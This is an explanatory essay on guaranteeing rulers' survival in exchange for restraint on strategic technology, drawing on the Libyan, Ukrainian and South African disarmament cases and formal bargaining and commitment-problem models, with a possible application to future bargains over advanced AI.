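# Guaranteeing Rulers' Survival in Exchange for Restraint in Strategic Technology

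## What does it mean to guarantee a ruler's survival in exchange for restraint?

Governments that want another country to give up a dangerous weapon mostly rely on threats, sanctions and economic rewards. Sometimes they also promise to leave the country's ruler in power, or at least alive. Muammar Qaddafi, who had seized power in Libya in 1969, renounced his nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes in December 2003. Two months earlier, he asked Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer negotiating with him in secret, whether the United States "would really fulfill its commitments" if he did so. Kappes said yes, and that President George W. Bush was a man of his word. He added that Bush could also be "a very serious-minded man" if he thought someone had dishonoured that word.

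Pauly (2025), in *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of a book on coercion, takes this version from George Tenet, then director of the CIA. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, gives a blunter version, in which Qaddafi wanted to know whether he could trust Bush and was told that he could if he disarmed. In both versions, the question was whether one man could trust another's word, which was separate from what Libya stood to gain, chiefly an end to American sanctions.

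Restraint here means giving up, limiting or not building a strategic technology. Libya gave up a weapons programme, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, and the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to build a bomb. Almost all past cases involve nuclear weapons, but governments may next have to strike such bargains over advanced AI.

A side payment is a benefit, often money or goods, that negotiators add to a bargain to win over a party who would otherwise refuse. When Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, the United States paid for destroying the missiles and silos, and Russia supplied reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), from Stanford's CISAC. Such payments go to a country, but a ruler also has a private payoff, which is what he personally gains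 or loses from an outcome. In 2003 Libya was pumping half as much oil as at its 1970s peak, so the country had good reason to want sanctions lifted, but Qaddafi also had personal risks to weigh. Tobey, a former member of Bush's National Security Council staff, points out that a leak about the talks would have embarrassed Qaddafi, and that embarrassment can be fatal to a despot because he needs to appear omnipotent. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq that December, Qaddafi balked at a nearly finished deal. Pauly attributes this to his fear that the Americans would come after him next whether or not he had weapons.

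A regime-survival guarantee is a formal or tacit promise either not to overthrow a ruler or regime or to protect them from overthrow. "Guarantee" is a loose term here that includes promises a diplomat would call mere assurances.

One can object that a promise not to overthrow a ruler gives him no new benefit. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, distinguishes assurances ("if you comply, I will not harm you") from inducements, which do provide a new benefit, and cites the view that only inducements resemble side payments. On this view, a promise not to invade a ruler who disarms is only part of the threat to invade him if he doesn't. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in a passage quoted in *Security Assurances* (Knopf, 2010), a threat to shoot a man if he takes one more step works only if he believes that stopping will save him.

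That seems right for a threat made purely over weapons. It fits less well where the stronger side also wants the ruler gone for other reasons. Pauly himself argues that from 1986 to 1998 Washington's main aim in Libya was Qaddafi's removal, driven largely by his support for terrorism, and that no nuclear concession would have satisfied it. Dropping such an aim gives a ruler something he did not have before, as does promising to defend him against third parties. A promise can reasonably be treated as a side payment if it removes a danger the ruler would have faced even without the weapons.

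### Ruler, regime and state

The ruler is a person. The regime is the people and institutions through which he rules, such as his family, party, army and secret police. The state is the country, with its territory and its seat at the United Nations, and it normally outlasts both the ruler and the regime.

Formal promises nearly always go to the state rather than to its ruler. Knopf defines security assurances as a state's attempts to convince other states that it will not cause, or will not allow, harm to their security. When Britain and Libya signed a Joint Letter on Peace and Security in 2006, each side promised not to use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence of either state". They did not promise to respect Qaddafi's continued rule. A government can keep promises like these and still shelter a ruler's rivals, indict his officials or freeze his family's bank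 accounts.

Protecting a regime is also different from protecting its ruler. A palace coup removes the ruler but leaves his generals in charge, so a foreign promise to respect "the regime" would give him little reassurance. Conversely, a ruler can stay in power while giving up members of his regime, as Qaddafi did in 1999, when Libya handed over two of its intelligence agents for trial over the Lockerbie airliner bombing and got UN sanctions suspended.

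South Africa is an odder case because disarmament served the regime's own interest. The apartheid government had secretly built a small nuclear arsenal, then dismantled it as white rule was ending. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book, Pauly (2025) argues that the regime's racist wish not to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government is enough to explain the decision. If he is right, the regime disarmed because it was about to lose power, and no foreign government had to promise anyone survival.

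### Four ways to fall

A promise is worth something to a ruler only if it covers a danger that he actually faces. There are roughly four:

1. Foreign attack. Another state's forces kill him, capture him or drive him out, as the American-led invasion did to Saddam Hussein in 2003. Qaddafi had a near miss in April 1986, when American aircraft bombed one of his homes.
2. A revolt with foreign help. Rebels at home do much of the fighting, and outsiders supply arms, money or air power.
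3. A purely domestic revolt or coup. Qaddafi came to power through a coup and survived an attempted one in 1993.
4. Loss of office followed by prosecution. The ruler leaves alive, and a court at home or abroad then puts him on trial.

A domestic revolt can become a foreign-backed one while it is under way. Smith (2012), in *The Emergence of International Justice as Coercive Diplomacy*, describes how Libyans rose against Qaddafi in early February 2011, after autocrats fell in the countries on either side. Foreign governments began to press him within days of the first clashes, and American and British air power later helped to bring him down. A government that joins a revolt after it has begun can say, with some justification, that it did not start it.

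The table compares four kinds of promise. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack. A positive guarantee is a promise to defend the recipient if someone else attacks. An amnesty is a promise not to prosecute, and an offer of exile is a promise of refuge in another country. The table's entries follow from these definitions, but a particular text could include broader promises.

| How the ruler falls | Negative assurance | Positive guarantee | Amnesty | Offer of exile |
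|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack | Covers attack by the promisor only | Covers attack by others | No | Saves his life if he leaves in time, not his office |
| Revolt with foreign help | Only if the promisor also forswears helping rebels | Only if the guarantor treats the foreign help as an attack | No | Saves his life if he leaves in time, not his office |
| Domestic revolt or coup | No | No, unless the guarantor also promises to defend him against his own people | No | Saves his life if he leaves in time, not his office |
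| Loss of office, then prosecution | No | No | Yes, in the courts of whoever grants it | Yes, for as long as the host refuses to hand him over |

Even a "yes" in the table depends on the guarantor acting when the ruler needs protection. Qaddafi received something close to a positive guarantee in 1981, when the Soviet Union promised him support against foreign aggression. In Pauly's reading, Qaddafi learned from the American raid five years later that he could not rely on that promise.

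The row for domestic revolts and coups is the emptiest, and for many autocrats it may be the one that matters most. Outsiders can help a ruler against these threats without sending troops. In the 1970s, before relations soured, the United States shared CIA estimates with Qaddafi about threats to him inside Libya. *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* (Nguyen, 2006) reported that Britain promised in 2006 to help Libya strengthen its defences. But military help is of uncertain value to a ruler who worries about coups, since his own officers might carry one out.

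Amnesty and exile are a different sort of offer because they protect the ruler personally but not his hold on power. A ruler who cares mainly about his own safety might accept one, but one who cares mainly about ruling would not, however reliable the host country.

### Assurances and guarantees

In American diplomacy, a "guarantee" is a stronger commitment than an "assurance". A speaker at Brookings (2014) explained that to an American, a guarantee means a commitment of military force, which NATO allies, Japan and South Korea have. Ukraine asked for guarantees in the early 1990s, but in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia gave it only assurances that they would respect its independence and borders and not use force against it. According to CISAC, the United States was unwilling to commit itself to fight, and the Senate would probably not have consented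 to a treaty with such a commitment.

An intermediate kind of promise causes some confusion. Specialists on nuclear treaties call it a "positive assurance", and they use both "positive" and "negative" only for assurances about nuclear threats. NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* defines a positive assurance as a nuclear power's pledge of immediate assistance to a non-nuclear state that suffers nuclear aggression or the threat of it. Assistance can mean much less than sending troops. In Budapest it meant asking the UN Security Council to act. Britain gave Libya a similar pledge in 2006 against chemical or biological attack. None of these pledges is a positive guarantee in the table's sense.

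In Ukraine's case, translation made the promise less clear. The English text of the Budapest Memorandum has "assurances" where the Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are equally authentic, have "guarantees". Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, thinks the drafters probably did this on purpose, since both languages have a closer word for "assurance", and that Ukraine's parliament would probably have rejected the weaker term. However, *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* describes a statement that officials read into the formal record, under which "guarantee" in the other versions meant only what "assurance" means in English. The negotiators therefore knew the commitment was the weaker one, but a member of parliament who read the text in Ukrainian may not have known.

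The English noun doesn't always show what is being promised either. Soldatenko notes that Richard Nixon once gave South Vietnam "absolute assurances" of retaliation "with full force". It is safer to classify a commitment by what the promisor promises to do, and against whom, than by what he calls it.

### Written, spoken and tacit promises

The recipient of a written promise can cite it later, but may have no court to enforce it. Some written promises are treaties and others are only political undertakings, and the signatories at Budapest left it unclear which kind they had made. The difference matters because breaking a treaty usually has worse consequences for a government, so reluctance to sign one hints at how firmly it means to keep its word, as Soldatenko argues. By that standard, the fact that the United States had no plans in 2006 to match Britain's letter to Libya suggests a weaker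 commitment.

Spoken promises are easier to give, but it is much harder to establish exactly what was promised. American negotiators told the Ukrainians that Washington would respond if Russia broke the memorandum, but that it would not send American forces. No public record shows exactly who said this or how large a response they had in mind. A public promise is somewhat firmer. In *Remarks on the Decision by Colonel Muammar Abu Minyar al-Qadhafi of Libya*, Bush (2003) announced Qaddafi's decision and offered leaders who give up such weapons "an open path to better relations", a line that Pauly quotes. Political scientists call such a statement a hand-tying signal, because going back on it would damage the leader's reputation.

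One side makes a tacit promise through its conduct, such as cancelling a military exercise or no longer calling for the ruler's removal, and the other side infers the promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2003 Bargain with Qaddafi* includes in its list of what Libya received that the United States "muted its opposition to his regime", which fairly describes an unwritten promise of survival.

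The parties to an unwritten promise can later disagree about whether it was made. An American official insisted in the government magazine eJournal USA that Washington and London had offered Libya no "specific promises or rewards". But Fox News' *U.S.: Al-Qaddafi Eager to End Weapons Programs* reports Qaddafi's son as saying that his father decided after receiving assurances that the United States was not plotting against him. Neither is a neutral witness, since Washington presumably did not want to look as though it had rewarded a dictator, and Qaddafi had told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he did not want to look as though he had capitulated.

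### Is the payment needed, and can a ruler believe it?

When a ruler asks for a guarantee, it is hard to tell whether he would agree without one, because rulers have an obvious reason to overstate what they need. Libya asked for non-aggression pacts in 2003 but went ahead without any written American promise. The spoken assurances may have been enough, or sanctions and fear might have persuaded Qaddafi anyway.

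A ruler must also decide whether he can believe the promise, a question Qaddafi put to Kappes. He gives up his weapons now, but the other side has to keep its word for as long as he lives, through changes of government and perhaps a revolt. The threats that make him negotiate may also make the promise less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. He can't be certain, though. Pauly treats every concession as a bet that punishment will not follow, and a frightened ruler will accept worse odds than a secure one. The question is whether the promise can be believable enough for a ruler to stake his life on it, given what he expects to happen if he refuses.

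## When does a ruler need a private payment to accept a deal his country would gain from?

Guaranteeing a ruler's survival is pointless if he would accept the deal anyway. One argument that most rulers would accept is that extra wealth matters less the more one already has, so two rivals who can safely share a very large prize have little reason to risk it by fighting for all of it.

### Why abundance favours sharing

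Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, and each side values a share at its square root, a simple way to express diminishing returns. A guaranteed half is then worth about 0.71, while an even chance of winning everything is worth only 0.50. A side would prefer the gamble to an equal split only if its chance of winning were above about 71%.

Even a strong favourite can do better by bargaining than by fighting. If each side values a share of the prize at the square root of that share, a side with an 80% chance of winning should settle for anything above 64%, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.80. Its rival, with a 20% chance, should settle for anything above 4%. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the favourite between 64% and 96% to a fight.

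Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies this reasoning in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) to a future in which AI greatly expands what the world can produce. He calls futures that nearly everyone would prefer "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms no one. He values wealth with a logarithm instead of a square root, so each doubling is worth the same.

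If two parties start with equal holdings, total resources grow by 50%, and one party ends up with 90% of them, the other is much poorer than when it started. If resources grow a thousandfold instead, the party left with 10% is still 200 times as rich as before. The winner also has little to gain from taking more than half, since on the logarithmic scale 90% is worth less than a tenth more to it than an equal split. If a failed grab left it with only its present holdings, it would need a 92% chance of success to justify trying, compared with 41% when growth is 50%.

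The argument works best for goods that growth can multiply. In a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler accepts that vast wealth would only partly soften rivalry over status, and that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Political office is a good that growth cannot multiply. A country a thousand times richer would still have only one head of government, and a ruler who expects to lose that job may not care much about the country's new wealth.

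### When a ruler's interests differ from his country's

States can have reason to bargain even without abundance or diminishing returns. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The expected value of war is 40 for each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40 to war.

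Rational states may still fail to reach such a bargain for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength that they want to misrepresent, or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal. But this reasoning treats each state as a single actor. Fearon separately lists another explanation for war, that leaders enjoy its benefits while other people bear the burden.

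Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) turned that explanation into a formal model. In the model, a war destroys part of each country's wealth, and the winner takes part of the loser's. A ruler's "political bias" is the share of the spoils he would collect divided by the share of his country's wealth he controls. A ruler who controls 10% of the wealth and would collect 40% of the spoils has a bias of 4. If the two shares are equal, his bias is 1 and he weighs the war as the country as a whole would.

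When both rulers have a bias of 1 and can bind themselves to keep the peace, one can always pay the other enough to prevent a war. If either ruler's bias is large enough, no payment to his country can prevent it. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. A ruler wants to attack if his bias is above 1.5. A neighbour with a bias of 1 would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, which is just enough to satisfy a ruler with a bias of 3. If both rulers have a bias of 3, both want war, and neither will pay the other to avoid it.

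By the same formulas, a ruler with a bias of 4 would hold out for 12.5, which is more than the 10 his neighbour is willing to pay. In the model, the money goes to the country, and the ruler takes the same share of it as he would of the spoils. A ruler who takes 40% would get 5 of the 12.5. If the neighbour could pay him that 5 directly, it would avoid the war for well under its limit. Direct payment does not always work, though, since a ruler who would keep all the spoils and had nothing at risk would want 20.

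Payments also carry two risks in the model. A payment makes its recipient richer and perhaps stronger, so if nothing binds him to peace, he may take the money and attack. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 does not. Payments also reward countries for having rulers who are hard to satisfy. A citizen with no personal interest in war might still prefer a biased ruler because such a ruler can extract money from neighbouring countries. Jackson and Morelli conclude that the availability of payments may indirectly cause war, since countries that choose such rulers can misjudge how far to push.

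The same mismatch can arise with a weapons programme as with a war. The country bears most of the cost of sanctions, while the ruler may get most of the benefit if the weapon keeps him in power. The mismatch is not limited to dictators. *The Political Economy of Warfare* models incumbents who have an edge in fighting wars and may start them for domestic political advantage, even against their country's interests. Bias can also fall below 1, for instance when an elected leader fears that losing a war would make him lose the next election.

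### What happens to rulers who fall

Jackson and Morelli measure a ruler's stake in wealth, although they let it stand for power too. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built and tested a model around a ruler's hold on office. In their account, a leader makes concessions more readily when the outcome of the dispute has little effect on his tenure, and when losing office would not be too bad for him. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars. They also use it to explain peace between democracies, whose leaders can usually expect a safe retirement.

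Germany's leaders in the First World War believed that signing a peace agreement would lead to their downfall, so the benefits to Germany gave them little reason to sign.

The two conditions call for different payments. A regime-survival guarantee addresses the danger of losing office, while an amnesty or exile addresses what would happen to the ruler afterward. A negotiator who offers the wrong one could give up a lot without making the ruler much more willing to accept the deal.

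### Do personal dictators seek nuclear weapons more often?

If private payoffs matter, they should matter most where a ruler can act alone with little resistance. In such regimes, which political scientists call personalist, the ruler controls appointments, the security forces and most policy, and the party and army have little independent power. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that these rulers are especially likely to see nuclear weapons as a solution to their fears about regime security, and that they face fewer constraints in pursuing them.

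Nuclear weapons appeal to rulers partly because the alternative is to rely on capable generals, who can organise a coup. Fear of a coup led Saddam Hussein to restrict communication even among his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme puts military capacity in the hands of scientists instead, and may deter foreigners from attacking or meddling.

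*Making it Personal*, a 2012 draft by Way and Weeks, covers 1946 to 2009. It counts each year of each regime as one observation and drops countries once they acquired a nuclear weapon. For the years to 1999, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether the ruler personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party body was a rubber stamp. For later years they relied on another scholar's classification. Because experts disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and ended, they ran the analysis on two lists of dates.

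On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of their years, against 2.1% for all other regimes. On the other list, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the number of neighbouring states, military and industrial capabilities, and income per head. In the models that left out countries with economies too small for a programme, personalist regimes had about five or six times the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons that other regimes had, depending on the list.

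They deliberately left some usual controls, such as past military disputes, out of their main models. Personalist rulers start more conflicts, so controlling for conflict could hide or distort part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result held when they added such variables as a check, and when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya from the data one at a time.

Way and Weeks also modelled the start of programmes alone, since personalist regimes might seem more likely to pursue a weapon only because they are slow to build one. Libya, for example, counts as pursuing a weapon for more than 30 years without getting one. In the first of these models, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to begin a programme in a given year. This is a fairer test of motive but a statistically weaker one, because the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts.

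The reason for the pattern is less clear. Nobody measured how much each ruler feared for his regime, and Way and Weeks suggest that grandiosity and weak domestic opposition also play a part. In an interview with the alumni magazine On Wisconsin, Weeks stressed that such leaders do not feel the international consequences of a nuclear programme in the way others do. A survival guarantee addresses only the fear of losing power, so a promise not to invade does little for a ruler who wants the bomb for prestige.

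Personalist dictatorships rose from 23% of autocracies in 1988 to 40% in 2010, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). But some dictators who sought nuclear weapons "failed spectacularly", as Braut-Hegghammer points out in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*. A ruler whose programme is failing gives up less by stopping, so if he knows it is failing, he should accept a smaller payment.

### A worked example

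In this invented example, a ruler values staying in office at 100 and losing it at 0. He can race to build a strategic technology, or accept a deal that limits it and would leave his country better off.

If the ruler races, he has a 60% chance of survival and a 50% chance of a private gain of 40, for example from prestige or from a firm his family owns. If he takes the deal, his chance of survival rises to 70%, and he gets 5 in extra wealth. A guarantee would raise his chance of survival by a further 10 percentage points if the other side honoured it. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to the other side doing so.

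| Choice | Survival in office | Private gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Deal | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Deal with guarantee | 70 + 10*q* | 5 | 75 + 10*q* |

The ruler refuses the plain deal because he would lose more in private gain than he would get in safety. With the guarantee, he accepts if 75 + 10*q* is at least 80, so *q*, the probability he assigns to the promise holding, must be at least 0.5.

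In general, let *V* be the value of office, and let *s* and *g* be the ruler's chance of survival and his expected private gain under each choice. If an honoured guarantee adds *d* to his chance of survival, he accepts when:

*q* ≥ [(*s*<sub>race</sub> − *s*<sub>deal</sub>) × *V* + *g*<sub>race</sub> − *g*<sub>deal</sub>] ÷ (*d* × *V*)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the ruler needs no guarantee. If it is above 1, that guarantee can't persuade him to accept the deal, however much he trusts it.

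Suppose the possible private gain from racing is 60 instead of 40. Racing is now worth 90, the gap is 15, and *q* would have to be 1.5, which is impossible. A stronger guarantee that added 20 points to the ruler's chance of survival might still work, since it would need a *q* of 0.75. But the deal already gives him a 70% chance, so no guarantee can add more than 30 points, which is not enough once the possible private gain exceeds 90.

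The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example, the ruler can enjoy his private gain even if he falls. If he could enjoy wealth and prestige only while in office, racing would be worth 72 to him and the plain deal 73.5, so he would accept without any guarantee. He would also accept without one if losing office meant death and he valued that at minus 100, because racing would then be worth 40 and the deal 45. Fear of a violent end pushes a ruler towards whichever choice keeps him in power, so it makes him more willing to accept a deal that makes him safer and less willing to accept one that makes him look weak.

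The example also assumes that a broken promise leaves the ruler no worse off than no promise. But a ruler who relied on the guarantee and neglected his defences might have only a 65% chance of survival if the other side broke it. He would then need a *q* of about 0.67.

The private payment could also be money. Another 5 in wealth would bring the plain deal up to 80 and close the first gap without a guarantee of survival. If the ruler takes a tenth of whatever goes to his country, an outside government would have to pay the country 50 to give him that 5, so paying him directly could be much cheaper. He could also receive the money before he gives anything up, whereas a guarantee can't be fulfilled in advance because it covers the rest of his life.

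Exile could also persuade the ruler to accept, but only if the offer of refuge depends on his taking the deal. Suppose he values a safe refuge at 20. Under the deal he would need it 30% of the time, so it adds 6 to the deal's value, and the deal beats racing by 81 to 80. If the refuge is open to him whatever he does, it also adds 8 to the value of racing, because he would need it 40% of the time. Racing's lead over the deal then grows from 5, without any refuge, to 7.

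Other governments can also make racing worse for the ruler instead of making the deal better. A threat that cut his chance of survival under racing from 60% to 55% would close the first gap if he believed it. But the threat may also lead him to lower his estimate of *q*, and past cases give him reason to worry. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost both their regimes and their lives.

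## Why are promises not to overthrow a ruler hard to believe?

A foreign government usually offers to leave a ruler alone because he has, or may soon have, a weapon that it wants him to give up. Once he has given it up, attacking him is less dangerous, and the government already has what it bargained for. If it then breaks its word, no court can make it stop. This commitment problem can arise even when the government means what it says, because its interests or leaders may change.

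### How much can a stronger state promise?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how a shift in power can wreck a bargain that would benefit both sides. He assumes that no state will settle for less than it could expect to get by fighting, so a promise to accept less in future isn't believable.

Suppose a ruler and a foreign power dispute something worth 100, such as control of the ruler's country, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. While the ruler is armed, the foreign power has a 30% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 24 to the foreign power (30% of 80) and 56 to the ruler. A deal that gave the ruler 60 and the foreign power 40 would be better for both.

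But if the ruler disarms and the foreign power's chance of winning rises to 70%, it could expect 56 from a war, so he can't trust it to settle for 40. The most it can credibly promise him is the remaining 44, which is less than he could expect from fighting while he still has his weapons. If disarming raised the foreign power's chance only to 50%, it could expect 40 from a war, and the deal would hold.

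The limit in this example is a rise of 25 percentage points. More generally, when both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition is that the bargain fails if the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. A ruler can therefore give up more strength without the bargain failing if a war would be very destructive. But a nuclear weapon deters largely by making war more destructive, so giving it up also reduces the damage an attacker would expect from a later war.

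Disarmament can also reduce the temptation to attack. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state goes to war because deterring an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate him. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union forever would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. A ruler who disarms lowers this kind of cost for his rivals. He becomes easier to overthrow, but they have less reason to do it, unless they wanted him gone for reasons other than his weapons.

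### Who enforces a promise by the powerful?

A similar problem arises inside a country. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain to an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. By the same reasoning, a ruler whose policies impoverish his country should be able to sell his power for a share of the gains from better policies. Acemoglu (2002) argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such deals often fail because the state enforces contracts, and nobody can enforce a contract against the state.

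In Acemoglu's model, a ruler can seize anything that citizens produce openly. Because they expect him to, they switch to less productive work that he can't tax, and his only remaining income is from natural resources. Everyone would gain if he stepped down in return for a regular payment slightly larger than that income. But once he has stepped down, he can't make the citizens pay, and if he stays, he can't commit to not seizing what they produce. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem.

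A ruler considering retirement in exchange for an amnesty or a pension faces the same problem, since the people promising it will hold power after he leaves and could break their promise. Powell describes how this problem can lead to war. A governing faction may fight a foreign enemy rather than accept a settlement that would leave the country richer, because victory would help it stay in office and its domestic rivals can't credibly promise to compensate it for losing office.

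Acemoglu allows that repeated dealings between rulers and citizens can partly solve this problem, because each side may keep its promises for fear of future retaliation. This probably helps a ruler who stays in office more than one who has left, because a former ruler has little power to retaliate.

### The assurance dilemma

A ruler could doubt a promise of survival even if nobody had threatened him, but threats give him more reason to. A government can make its threat more believable by moving forces to his border, recruiting allies and having its legislature pass sanctions. But each step also gives the government more ways to hurt him after he complies, or gives more people a say in whether to end the pressure.

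This problem is the assurance dilemma. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) treats it as a special kind of commitment problem, in which the ruler's first concern is whether he will be punished as soon as he complies. If he expects to be, he has no reason to concede, but he may still accept a deal that he fears the other side will break years later.

The ruler must first consider whether the other side is bargaining at all. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Pauly gives an American example in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush told the Taliban government of Afghanistan to hand over Osama bin Laden or share his fate, and later explained that exposing the Taliban's defiance would strengthen the justification for a military strike.

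Even a sincere government may want several things at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was under pressure over both its nuclear programme and apartheid. Its leaders refused to give way on the programme because they expected the sanctions to continue over apartheid. Pauly calls such demands entangled, and he proposes attaching a separate punishment to each one, so that a single concession brings some relief. To do this, a government has to decide which demands matter most, and groups that care about the others are likely to resist. Ronald Reagan's administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. If one of the demands is that the ruler himself should go, the government has to drop it, because separating it from the rest won't reassure him much.

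A ruler may also face several governments, or several centres of power within one, and a bargain with one of them doesn't bind the others. In 1757 French forces accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in colonial North America, and allowed it to leave. France's Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles and expected plunder as their only reward, attacked the retreating column. Pauly treats the attack as a case of a coercer losing control of its coalition, not as French deception.

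The remedy is to buy such spoilers off, win them over or keep them out of the talks. Excluding them may work only for a while, but Pauly argues that even temporary exclusion helps, because preventing a bargain is easier than undoing one. A spoiler is harder to manage when it is a legislature with its own legal powers. In 2017 the US Congress limited the president's freedom to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election, which gave Russia less reason to believe any president who offered to lift them.

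Finally, compliance may require a ruler to admit to a secret programme. The admission reveals that he was more dangerous or more deceitful than the other side had thought, and the other side may respond with new demands or decide that it can't make a deal with him. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes but, according to Pauly, admitted only to the past work it thought its opponents already knew about. This looked to them like continued deception. Captured recordings show that Saddam Hussein came to see his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to go without inspectors.

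A government can address this problem by showing the ruler what it already knows, so that his confession will contain few surprises. American and British officials did this with Libya before it disarmed. This approach requires good intelligence and may expose the government's sources.

### Does strength make assurances less believable?

Pauly cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% and 31% of the time, and a broader one in which stronger states achieved their aims 36% of the time. We would expect strong states to succeed more often than not if power and resolve were enough. The figures fit his theory but don't prove it, because threats can also fail when a government asks for too much or the target thinks it is bluffing.

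Pauly also counted threats and assurances in the National Security Strategies that American administrations have published since 1987. On average, the documents contain thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Private promises would not appear in them, so the ratio is better evidence of what officials emphasise in public than of what they offer in negotiations.

Attempts to stop nuclear programmes have a better record. Pauly counts 21 attempts that used economic or military threats, of which 15 produced a bargain, a success rate of 71%. But he counts any nuclear concession as a success, including cancelling a purchase or closing a single facility, and some of the concessions proved temporary. Pauly says that the success rate alone is not evidence for or against the assurance dilemma.

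In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) used an experiment to test more directly whether strength undermines assurances. They presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. They varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past when others met its demands. They also measured how much participants believed China's threats separately from how much they believed its assurances, which is hard to do with historical cases.

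People were more willing to give in when they believed China would both punish defiance and hold back if the United States complied. Making China more powerful made its threats more believable but its assurances less believable. A record of restraint made its assurances more believable.

This supports the idea that strength has opposite effects on threats and assurances, but the survey respondents had nothing at stake. They were also judging a danger to their country, while a dictator judges a danger to himself. Cebul and colleagues analysed a "quasi-elite" part of their sample separately, but those respondents were also in a very different position from a ruler who fears for his life.

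Cebul and colleagues also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis on the American confrontation with Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Jervis argued that the Bush administration weakened its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up his forbidden weapons. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's ministers, had already complained during the inspections after the Gulf War that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not.

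Weak states may have another reason to resist. The political scientist Todd Sechser argues that they sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to look tough and discourage future demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a state gains nothing by giving in if it expects more demands whatever it does.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. Sechser suggests that strong states offer side payments to make up for the damage to a weak state's reputation. Pauly objects that bribes do not reduce the suspicion. Pauly seems right about a ruler who expects his enemies to overthrow him whatever he does, since such a ruler has little use for money unless he can take it into exile.

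### Would anyone punish a ruler who had complied?

Punishing a ruler who has already given way looks irrational. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, war would hurt it far more, and breaking its word makes the next ruler harder to persuade. Many theories of coercion therefore assume that punishment stops once the target complies. Kydd and McManus reach a partly similar conclusion from a model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. They find that threats are useful in a wide range of negotiations, but that states need assurances only when war would result without them.

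Pauly replies that this reasoning treats a state as a single actor whose preferences never change. A president may want to lift sanctions but fail to persuade the legislature, or may change his mind because of something he learns from the ruler's confession. Some governments also see a benefit in hitting a rival who has conceded, because it weakens him further and warns others. After Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, called for air strikes even after the crew's release, arguing that "we should not give the impression that we will stop".

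The objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Pauly expects promises of sanctions relief to be harder to believe than promises not to invade, because a government has to act to lift sanctions but can keep a promise not to invade by doing nothing. A ruler who fears an invasion can take some comfort from how much it would cost the invader. A ruler who fears a revolt can take less, because supporting rebels who are already fighting costs a foreign government much less than waging its own war.

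### What could make a promise more believable?

The two sides can exchange concessions in stages, so that neither loses much if the other cheats at one stage. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. They never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if one concession shifts it a lot, as handing over a mountain pass might. Dismantling some weapons programmes probably involves such a step, for example giving up the last few warheads.

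Even if dividing a deal into stages prevents a war, the weaker side may not do well. In Fearon's model, one state keeps demanding more, each time as much as its rival will accept without fighting. In practice, one side's steps may also be easier to reverse, since a government can reimpose sanctions in a day, while a ruler might need years to rebuild a dismantled plant.

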